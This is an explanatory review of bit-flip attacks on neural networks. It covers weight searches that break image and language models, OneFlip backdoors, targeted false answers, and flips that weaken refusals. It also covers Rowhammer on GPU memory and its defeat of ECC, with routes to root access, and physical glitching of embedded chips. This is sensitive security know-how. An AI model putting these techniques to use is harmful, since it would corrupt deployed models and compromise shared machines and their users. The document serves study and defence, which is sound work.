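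Ten flips chosen by the data-free method, or by a version that also runs the model once on random input, reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of 48 ImageNet models. Two flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. By contrast, many of the models showed no consistent loss even after 100,000 random sign flips.

The researchers also flipped one sign bit in each of two models that locate objects in photographs. One still traced the outline of a dog accurately but mislabelled it. The other no longer detected the dog and instead detected a bird on its tail.

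### One flip in a language model

Accuracy on a test is one way to measure damage to a language model. Another is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment (the token) that came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform choice among eight tokens. Because the formula averages logarithms, a few confident mistakes can raise perplexity sharply. If the same model gave every tenth correct token a probability of one in a trillion, its perplexity would rise to about 103.

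*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* applied its sign-flip method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Two flips in two different experts reduced the model's score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero and made it repeat the same sentence over and over. This is surprising because each expert processes only a minority of tokens. The researchers suggest that a corrupted expert spoils the model's internal representations of some early tokens, and that later tokens then draw on those representations.

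Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for single flips that would be enough by themselves. They scored each weight by

score = |gradient| × largest change that one flip can make

and counted only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. Take an FP16 weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would make it 32,768, so the method rules this flip out. Flipping the sign gives −0.5, the largest change it allows. The limit makes the damaged weight harder to spot and avoids crashes. In one FP32 model, an unrestricted gradient search stopped after four flips because of a numerical error, with the model still 73% accurate, while the restricted score found one flip that took accuracy to zero.

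Scoring every weight of a 14-billion-parameter model would be slow. No bit flip can change a weight by more than the full range of its layer, so the search can skip any weight whose gradient times that range is too small to reach the current top 100, along with every weight in the layer with a smaller gradient. For Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 weights to score. The program then flipped each of the 100 best candidates in turn and tested the model on 100 questions. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

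A single bit flip reduced accuracy to zero in all seven models that Guo and colleagues tested in BF16, a 16-bit format with the exponent range of FP32. They report the best of three runs. The tests included multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, so a score of zero probably means that the model had stopped giving valid answers. Flipping a bit found using one test usually lowered scores on others too. In Qwen3-8B, a flip found using the multiple-choice questions also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 62% to zero.

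### From language models to vision-language models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination further. If the language model is public, an attacker could search it for damaging bits and flip the bits at the same positions in the new model without seeing its weights. *Terminal Brain Damage* had similarly found that when a developer built an image classifier by reusing the early layers of a public network unchanged, the vulnerable weights in those layers remained vulnerable.

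In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on three public language models and nine vision-language models built from them. Using 8-bit weights, they flipped the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five search methods, one at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 bits had each effect.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B: perplexity of 1,000 or more | Llama-2-7B: accuracy at least halved | Vision models built on Llama-2-7B: accuracy at least halved | Mistral-7B: accuracy at least halved | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy at least halved |
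|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest weights, plus one run on random input | 5 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Activation outliers | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AttentionBreaker (evolutionary search) | 61 | 1 | 64 | 62 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 0 | 2 | 44 | 3 |

When flipped, all 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama-2-7B also at least halved the accuracy of the vision-language models built on it, and 62 or 63 of the 64 bits from Mistral-7B did the same to the models built on Mistral-7B. Many of the damaged models answered most questions with the same output, often a blank line.

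In the AttentionBreaker results for Llama-2-7B itself, 61 of the 64 bits raised perplexity from its normal 8.4 to above 1,000, but only one halved accuracy. This difference is largely due to the test, which used four-option questions. Llama-2-7B answered 47.1% of them correctly before the attack, and a model that guesses gets 25%. That is a fall of 47%, so reducing the model to guessing would not count as halving its accuracy. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so guessing would cut its accuracy by 61%. The vision-language models were given open-ended questions, so guessing did not set a similar floor for their accuracy.

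The damaged Llama-2-7B was also worse than its accuracy suggests. For 60 of the 64 bits, its most probable output was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. It could maintain its score only on a test that compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored all other outputs.

Gemma-2-2B was hard to damage. Only progressive bit search found bits that halved its accuracy, three in all. The same was true of the vision-language models built on Gemma, where this method found five or six such bits in each. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma has fewer extreme activations but did not test this. Guo and colleagues also found the newer Gemma 3 12B the hardest model to damage through its 8-bit weights, where no single flip was enough. When they also allowed flips in the few numbers that an 8-bit model keeps in 16-bit format, one flip reduced its accuracy to zero.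 Gemma's resistance may therefore depend on which of its numbers an attacker can change.

### Random flips and rare disasters

Random sign flips do little damage to language models, though more than they do to image classifiers. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips, and the smaller Nemotron Nano scored 92% after 100, down from 94%. Flipping the top exponent bit of just one randomly chosen weight did far more damage, reducing Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%, so an attacker who can flip those bits hardly needs to search for vulnerable weights.

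Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, randomly flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10^-4, or as many as 300,000 flips across its 125 million weights. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

Liu and Chen then took some of the catastrophic trials apart and found individual flips that could cause the collapse alone. The weights they traced all multiplied the same activation, number 706 in one layer. If a weight changes by Δw, the layer's output changes by

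change in output = activation × Δw

Activation 706 reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip does at least 30 times as much damage there as at most neighbouring positions. Hundreds of thousands of random flips usually miss such a position or do little harm to it, but a search can find it directly. The finding led Liu and Chen to a defence that spreads large activations over many positions.

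### Number format, outlier weights and layer

The number format limits how far a flip can move a weight. Guo and colleagues found 40 flips that could each break Qwen3-14B in BF16 on the multiple-choice test, but only two in its 8-bit weights. Both counts are minimums, since the search tried only 100 candidates in each round. Rakin and colleagues saw no clear relation between the number of flips they needed and whether weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits, so using fewer than 8 bits does not necessarily help.

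Integer formats usually set the step size so that the largest weight in a layer is stored as the highest possible number, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The top bit is worth 128 steps in the 8-bit format and 8 steps in the 4-bit format, so flipping it in either format changes a weight by slightly more than the largest weight in the layer.

One outlier weight makes the whole layer more fragile. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and a top-bit flip moves any weight by 1.28. Adding a single weight of 12.7 raises the step to 0.1, so the same flip moves any other weight by 12.8. Giving each column of weights its own step size, as Liu and Chen did, confines the effect to the outlier's column. Outliers are also the best targets for sign flips, and they widen the range that Guo and colleagues allow for a flipped weight.

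Errors in early layers pass through all the later ones and often grow. When Rakin and colleagues limited the search to the first layer of a VGG16 model with ten categories, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. A weight's layer can also matter more than its size. In ShuffleNetV2, another image classifier, the largest weights are in the late layers, and flipping the signs of the five largest reduced accuracy by only 0.39%. One flip in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9%.

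The location of the critical bits varies more among language models. Guo and colleagues found them clustered near the start of Llama 3.1 8B but in layers 11 to 17 of Gemma 3 12B. When they excluded the most vulnerable part of the Llama model from the search, they found 18 damaging flips elsewhere, so protecting that part alone would not have been enough.

Larger networks are not clearly safer from bit flips. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) lists greater vulnerability in larger networks among the field's early findings, but *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* found no clear relation between size and vulnerability in five families of image models. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count vulnerable weights or measure their share of all weights. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, doubling the width of a network's layers increased the number of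 vulnerable weights but left their share at about half.

### False answers and endless ones

An attacker who wants to give a model one specific flaw but keep it working has a harder time finding which bits to flip. In an early example, *Terminal Brain Damage* found 141 weights in a small digit-reading model where a bit flip could make the model misread a chosen handwritten 4 as a 6 while losing less than 5% of its overall accuracy.

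*TFL* did this for language models. Its search favours flips that make a chosen false answer more likely and penalises those that reduce accuracy on unrelated questions. With 3 to 14 flips, three models named the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain. Plausible errors took fewer flips than absurd ones. Qwen3-8B needed four flips to answer "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo", but 32 to give two names unrelated to the questions, because it initially assigned those names much lower probabilities.

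For this purpose the last layer was the best place to search, since it directly sets the probability of each token. A search of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B needed only 4 flips, compared with 13 for the last layer, but the model could then no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. The last-layer attack may also have reduced Llama's accuracy on factual questions, which was 36% afterwards, compared with 61% after a different attack in the same comparison that flipped 50 bits.

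*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted bit flips to agents, which carry out a task in several steps. According to Liu and Chen, the attack can change which tools an agent uses and its final output. Other researchers have used bit flips to make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues, whose attack keeps a model writing, first looked for experts that are rarely active on ordinary tokens but often active when the model produces the token that ends an answer. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, scores each expert and selects those with the highest scores. The researchers stored the router's inputs from a few runs and recalculated the scores with each candidate bit flipped, so they did not have to rerun the whole model. They kept the flips that most often stopped the router from selecting the experts they had identified.

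The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912% in the length of answers, comes from switching off the experts by hand rather than by flipping bits, as an upper limit on what flips could achieve. The paper calls generation "infinite" when it reaches a limit of 1,024 tokens, so an answer can grow 60-fold only if it was originally about 17 tokens or shorter. Some of the tests asked only for a category label. For a customer who normally receives long answers, the cost would rise by a much smaller multiple.

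### What the simulations assume

Nearly all these searches require the exact weights. Even the sign-flip method, which needs no data, must read the weights to find the largest ones. Wang and colleagues relaxed this requirement for the vision-language models, but only for attackers who know which public model the developer started from.

Simulations also let the attacker flip any bit, which *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) calls "ideal bit targeting". In real memory, only some cells flip, and a given cell may flip only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore limited its search to bits that the victim's memory could flip in the necessary direction. The number of flips found in simulation can also be too high, because a better search may find a smaller set. An attack on ResNet-50 took 11 flips in 2019, but the sign-flip method, using one run on random input,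 later removed 99.4% of the model's accuracy with a single flip.

Most simulations also leave out memory protection. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let it repair a limited number of errors, commonly one flipped bit in each block of data. Attacks that need only one flipped bit look the most alarming in simulation, but they may be the first to fail on a machine with ECC, because an isolated flip is the easiest error to repair.

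People can judge these assumptions very differently. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* simulated bit flips in a cache of intermediate results that a server reuses when several requests begin with the same text. Such a flip can affect only the requests that share that text, whereas a flip in the weights can affect any request. The researchers reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers and proposed a patch, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

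## Bit flips produced in computer and GPU memory

To flip specific bits of a model on a real machine, an attacker has to get those bits into memory cells that can flip.

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. This memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), like a computer's main memory. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must regularly refresh each cell by reading its value and writing it back. GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics cards, refreshes every cell at least once every 32 milliseconds. *GPUHammer* measured a refresh interval of about 22 milliseconds on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that most GPU experiments have used.

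### Why rapid access disturbs neighbouring rows

DRAM cells lie in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read one value, the chip must activate the whole row containing it, and only one row in a bank can be active at a time. Each activation causes slight electrical interference, which makes cells in nearby rows leak charge a little faster. A few activations do no harm because the next refresh restores it. Thousands of activations between two refreshes can drain a weak cell so far that it reads as the opposite value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

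The number of activations needed has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 for DDR3, an older generation of main memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power type in *GDDRHammer*. In their own tests of 16 A6000 cards, the typical figure was around 11,000. An attacker has time for many more, because a bank needs only about 45 nanoseconds between activations, which allows about 490,000 in an interval of 22 milliseconds.

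Ordinary programs rarely come close to these numbers because processors keep recently used data in caches, so reading the same value again does not normally reach the DRAM. An attack therefore has to bypass the caches.

### Built-in refresh defences

Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called Target Row Refresh into memory chips. The chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, about 16 per bank in some designs, and other designs only sample recent activity. An attacker can therefore also activate many decoy rows, so that the chip misses the rows used in the attack. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which decoys made Rowhammer work again on roughly 30% of DDR4 modules.

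Counting the activations of every row would make decoys useless. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has specified such a scheme and a command that gives a busy chip extra time to refresh. Manufacturers have been slow to use these features. Hu and colleagues cite work reporting that DDR5 modules advertise support for the extra refresh command, but that the processors tested never send it.

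### From a flipped bit to a damaged model

The attacker first needs to run a program on the hardware that holds the model. Some cloud services let several customers share one GPU, either in turns or simultaneously. On a private workstation, any untrusted software that uses the GPU could carry out the attack.

The attacker also needs a vulnerable cell. The locations of these cells differ between chips, so attackers search for them in the memory allocated to them. Whether a cell flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 depends largely on which value it represents with a charge. On one A6000 GPU, Hu and colleagues produced 347 flips from 0 to 1, the harmful direction for a top exponent bit, and only 32 from 1 to 0.

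Finally, the right weight has to end up in that cell. The attacker can release the memory containing the cell just before the victim's program allocates memory, hoping that the system reuses it for the model. The system allocates memory in blocks called pages, and the attacker may be able to influence which page of weights occupies the vulnerable cell, but not where a weight lies within its page. A page of main memory is often 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, so a random vulnerable cell has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching the position of one chosen bit. The default page on NVIDIA's GPUs is 2 megabytes, or nearly 17 million bits. An attacker who can use the top exponent bit of any FP16 weight has much better odds, since one bit in 16 qualifies.

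### Attacks on model weights

DeepHammer, published in 2020, attacked neural networks stored in a computer's main memory by flipping a chain of chosen bits. At the time, nobody had produced Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card.

In 2025, *GPUHammer* produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an A6000 GPU with ECC switched off. The card has 384 banks, so the experiment covered about 1% of its memory. Hu and colleagues put the search time at roughly 30 hours. GPUs had looked like a difficult target because they take about four times as long as ordinary processors to fetch a value from memory, and a simple attack program managed only about 100,000 activations per refresh interval. *GPUHammer* reached nearly 500,000 by making many requests in parallel.

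Eight flips are far too few for an attacker to hit chosen bits, but a single flip was enough to lower the accuracy of each of five image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3) by 56 to 80 percentage points. Much of this drop is due to the number format, because the flips could hit the top exponent bit of FP16 weights.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that one flip can also plant a backdoor, using an attack called OneFlip. The attacker enlarges a weight that connects an internal feature to the answer they want, then designs a trigger that makes this feature very strong. Suppose the weight is 0.75 in FP32. Flipping the lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1 doubles it to 1.5. On ordinary images the feature has a value of about 0.1, so the flip adds less than 0.1 points to the attacker's answer and has almost no effect. The trigger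 raises the feature to 20, which adds 30 points instead of the 15 it would have added before the flip, enough to beat a correct answer with a score of 20.

A backdoor of this kind is harder to produce than the damage in *GPUHammer*. The attacker has to know the weights to choose which one to change and to design the trigger, and also needs a vulnerable memory cell that matches the chosen bit.

### From the model to the whole machine

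In 2026, three attacks used GPU bit flips to take control of the machine instead of damaging a model directly. They flipped bits in the page tables, which record the physical memory that each program may use. A flip can make one of the attacker's own entries point to the wrong part of memory. If that part holds another page table, the attacker's program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

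Hu and colleagues went on from there to read and change all of the computer's main memory. Only 9.2% of the flips they found were in a usable position, but once they located one, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials. Sixteen of the 17 A6000 cards they tested produced flips, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. None of the eight cards they tested from the next generation, Ada, produced any.

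The attack in *GDDRHammer* and the similar GeForge attack worked with the computer's IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a computer with the IOMMU switched on. They used the compromised GPU to alter data that it was allowed to change and that NVIDIA's driver trusted. The altered data triggered errors in the driver, which runs with high privileges, and gave the attacker root access, or full control of the operating system.

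Control of GPU memory also allows other attacks on a model. Lin, Yan and colleagues copied a language model's weights. They also reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs much of the arithmetic for neural networks. The weights stayed intact, so comparing them with a trusted file would not have revealed the change. An attacker with this much access can also overwrite any weight directly, without waiting for a vulnerable memory cell to line up with it.

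All three attacks assumed that ECC was off. This is realistic for some rented hardware, since Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. On these cards, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

The usual form of ECC, called SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting), corrects one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two. A simple code of this type stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. When the memory reads a block, the decoder looks for the valid pattern that differs from the block in the fewest bits.

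| Flips in the block | What 0000 might become | Nearest valid pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0100 | 0000 | Corrected to 0 |
| Two | 0110 | 0000 and 1111 are equally near | Error detected, but not corrected |
| Three | 0111 | 1111 | "Corrected" to 1, which is wrong |

If a code stores four copies of a bit and three of them flip, the decoder changes the one correct copy and records a successful repair. Real codes work on the same principle but need far fewer additional bits. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave the data closer to a wrong pattern than to the right one.

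NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code that its graphics cards use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor*, from the errors they caused, that each block of 128 bits has 8 check bits. A code that detects every double flip in 128 bits of data needs 9 check bits, so either the actual code differs slightly or some double flips also go undetected.

ECC can repair any number of flips if each is in a different block. It protects only stored data and does not detect when a processor calculates a wrong result.

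### GPUThor

Error-correcting codes (ECC) had already failed to stop Rowhammer on the DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory of ordinary computers, and Hu and colleagues called ECC a stopgap for GPUs. It had still stopped every known attack on GPUs, because those attacks flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell in the same block.

Lin, Qu and colleagues produced many more flips than earlier GPU attacks, which had activated decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. Their attack activated the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys, as attacks on ordinary computer memory had done for years, while still evading the refresh defence. They tested four banks on each of four types of NVIDIA Ampere workstation card.

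| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 | Accuracy down by 56–80 points |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| *GDDRHammer* | A6000 | 758 | Access to all main memory, IOMMU off |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 | Control of the computer |
| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 | Control of the computer |
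| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the computer, also with ECC on |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 | Control of the computer |

The paper bases its claim of at least 500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on a comparison between an A5000 and an A6000. Between A6000 cards, the increase over *GDDRHammer* is about 150-fold, which was still enough to shorten the complete attack on an A6000 without ECC from 21.9 hours to about a minute.

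Across the 16 banks, with ECC off, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These numbers are close to what chance would produce. If n flips fall at random among N blocks,

expected number of double flips ≈ n² / 2N

A bank of the A5000 has about 4.2 million blocks and had an average of 23,597 flips, which gives 66 double flips (two flips in the same block) per bank, or about 265 in four banks. The same calculation for all four cards gives about 335. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips. For *GPUHammer*, with two flips per bank, the chance that both fell in the same block was about one in 8 million. ECC therefore looked almost perfect in 2025, although the code was no stronger then.

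The researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let customers enable ECC. In about four days, across four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or roughly one an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours, which comes from a single bank. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would crash about every 20 minutes.

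Restarting a cloud server can take about 18 minutes, so hourly crashes would make it unavailable for nearly a quarter of the time. The A6000 also replaces a memory row with a spare after each uncorrectable error, and each bank has only eight spares. One bank ran out within 18 hours, and the card marked itself as eligible for return to the manufacturer. A dishonest owner could use this to get a free replacement.

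The A6000 also produced one silent error. When three bits flipped in one block, ECC flipped a fourth and recorded the error as corrected. The researchers used this error to gain root access to the computer while both ECC and the IOMMU were on.

Double flips gave the attacker another route, because programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error and can still use the corrupted data. In 26 of the 94 cases, the flips were in a suitable place to corrupt a page table. This route gave the attacker root access only when the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable flips without crashing the card took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that nobody else was using the card.

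The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports both that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on and that the 387 double flips occurred with ECC on. The experiments did not use these flips to corrupt a model's weights directly with ECC on. That would work poorly, because most double flips crash the card first, leaving one silent error in about four days. The greater danger to a model is an attacker who gains control of the machine and can then change the weights at will.

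### How manufacturers responded

After *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA published a security notice in July 2025 stating that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was accurate for *GPUHammer*. NVIDIA gave Hu and colleagues the same advice. After the *GPUBreach* researchers reported their findings, NVIDIA told them it might update the notice, and Google paid them a $600 reward.

Lin, Qu and colleagues informed NVIDIA of the new attack on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's next notice to 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but together with an enabled and properly configured IOMMU. It also advises customers to use data-centre products where they need more assurance, to review how they share GPUs between users, and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets.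 OSG adds that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete fix on its own.

A properly configured IOMMU would block the route through double flips, but the silent error gave the attacker root access even with the IOMMU on. Monitoring can also miss attacks. A sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal one, but Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. A silent error does not trigger the replacement of a row, so the record of row replacements does not show it. An owner who keeps untrusted programs off the GPU does not depend on the IOMMU or monitoring, but this is harder for a company that rents out GPU time.

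AMD also recommended ECC for its GDDR6 cards. Its bulletin on *GPUHammer* states that ECC will either fix or report the corruption, which is true of one or two flips in a block but not of three. The GPU experiments described here all used NVIDIA cards, so they do not show how many flips an attacker could cause on AMD's.

### High-bandwidth memory in AI servers

The cards on which researchers have produced flips are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Cloud providers rent out some of them for AI work, but large AI servers mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several layers of DRAM inside the processor's package. Results for one type of memory may not apply to the other.

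Lin, Qu and colleagues tried their attack on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 memory, and found no flips. NVIDIA said in a statement reported by The Next Web that the same method also caused no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e, a later version of HBM2. But the tests on the A30 and the other additional cards covered only 1 gigabyte of memory each and used patterns developed for GDDR6. Some cards with GDDR6 had no flips either, including the A10, whose processor is from the same generation as the A6000's. A different refresh defence could explain this, in which case another pattern might still work.

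HBM cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on programmable circuit boards, which gave them direct control over the memory. Bits flipped in every row they tested. The weakest row had a flip after only 14,531 activations, which took 1.3 milliseconds. In the worst case, 247 of the 8,192 bits in a row flipped. That is nearly four in every 128 bits on average, more than SECDED codes can handle.

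In a related effect, RowPress, a row disturbs its neighbours by staying active for a long time. In tests, keeping a row active for 35 microseconds, the longest the standard allows, reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit by a factor of more than 200 on average. When the row stayed active for 16 milliseconds, far beyond that limit, one activation was enough.

Olgun and colleagues switched off refresh and ECC for their main tests because they were measuring the physical weakness of the HBM2 chips. A program on a GPU cannot switch off either one, and it has much less control over timing. In a separate test, the researchers found an undocumented refresh defence in one chip and worked out how to bypass it. They did not attack a GPU, and HBM2 is several years old. HBM3 and later versions add error correction inside the memory chips, which makes single flips harder to observe but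 can still fail when several bits flip together.

Data-centre GPUs also handle errors differently. According to NVIDIA, cards such as the A100 and H100 have error containment, which limits the effect of an uncorrectable error on other programs. An attacker who caused a double flip might therefore crash only the affected program instead of the whole card. Containment would not help against a triple flip that ECC wrongly corrects, because the card would not detect the error. Lin, Qu and colleagues argue that their attack could still succeed on an A100 for this reason. However, that would require triple flips in the A100's HBM, and they produced no flips in the one HBM card they tested.

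## Glitching embedded chips with pulses, voltage and lasers

Rowhammer works only on DRAM. A small camera, drone or industrial controller may run its model on a microcontroller, a single chip that keeps the weights in its own flash memory and has no DRAM. An attacker with physical access to the device can instead disturb the chip directly.

### How a glitch causes an error

After each tick of a chip's clock, signals travel through logic circuits, and at the next tick storage cells capture the result. This works only if

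logic delay + setup time ≤ time between ticks

where the setup time is how long the result must hold steady before the capture. At 32 million ticks a second, the chip has about 31 nanoseconds. If the logic takes 25 nanoseconds and the setup 1, the result is ready in time. A dip in the supply voltage slows the transistors, and if the delay grows to 35 nanoseconds, the cells capture an old or half-finished value. A clock glitch has the same effect by making a tick come too early. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults.

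The effect of a glitch depends on what the chip is handling when it occurs. A corrupted instruction often has the same effect as a skipped one. If the glitch corrupts a pixel or a weight on its way from memory, the model calculates with a wrong number.

To cause an electromagnetic glitch, an attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a sudden current through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring, which can disrupt the chip's timing or change stored bits. A laser creates a current in the transistors it hits and can change a single bit.

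The prices in the table come from Liu, Wang and colleagues and from *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022), which assesses published attacks, mostly on cryptography.

| Method | Where it acts | What the attacker needs | Rough cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Whole chip, at a chosen moment | Wires to the power supply | $30–600 |
| Clock | Whole chip, at a chosen tick | A chip that takes its clock signal from outside | $50–600 |
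| Electromagnetic pulse | One region of the chip | A coil next to the chip, which can stay in its package | A few hundred dollars home-made, about $30,000 for a full bench |
| Laser | One or a few bits | A chip with its package cut open | $500 home-made, $50,000–100,000 for a full bench |

Attackers can sometimes cause voltage and clock glitches without physical access. Breier and Hou describe attacks that used software to push a phone's processor beyond safe limits through its power-management controls.

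Liu, Wang and colleagues give success rates of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These are examples from individual experiments. A low rate may not matter much if the attacker can retry quickly, since at 1,000 attempts a minute, an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts takes a minute on average.

### Skipped instructions

A classifier usually ends by turning its scores z into probabilities:

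probability of class i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + ...)

A microcontroller adds up the softmax terms in a loop, one for each class. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack that used a clock glitch to end this loop after the first class. The sum then contains only e^(z_1), so for every input the first class gets a probability of 1 and the others stay at 0.

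Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, used laser and electromagnetic pulses to skip instructions on a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. A single electromagnetic pulse could end a convolution early, corrupt a bias or change how an activation function behaved. Position matters a great deal in such attacks. Earlier laser attacks on activation functions on a simpler chip needed 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons.

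### One pulse and four number formats

A pulse can also change weights while they are in memory. *The Weight of a Bit* measured how the damage depends on the number format. The researchers stored each of four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. They loaded the weights into a 4-megabyte memory chip without error correction, fired one electromagnetic pulse and read the contents back. The models were larger than the chip, so each test replaced one 4-megabyte piece of a model with its damaged copy. They then ran each of the 352 damaged models on 4,096 ImageNet photographs, using an undamaged graphics card.

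One pulse changed an average of 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or at least 2 million bits in 4 megabytes. In simulation, 13 well-chosen flips had been enough to ruin ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy before the pulse and after damage to a piece from the front, middle or back of the model. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Model and format | Before | Front damaged | Middle damaged | Back damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
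| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

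The FP32 and FP16 ResNets, which are not in the table, all dropped to nearly the accuracy of random guessing, regardless of where the damage was. A pulse turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a piece into NaN, and others grew to around 10^38. The FP16 pieces had fewer NaNs, about 0.1%, but this was still enough to ruin nearly every model.

The 8-bit format resisted best, even though each pulse damaged about four times as large a share of the model as it did in FP32. An 8-bit VGG-11 fills 32 pieces, while an FP32 one fills 127. But the paper's main result, that the 8-bit VGG-11 keeps around 70% accuracy, applies only to damage in the middle of the model. One layer there takes up about 98 megabytes, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. Damage to the front of the model ruined every model in the table.

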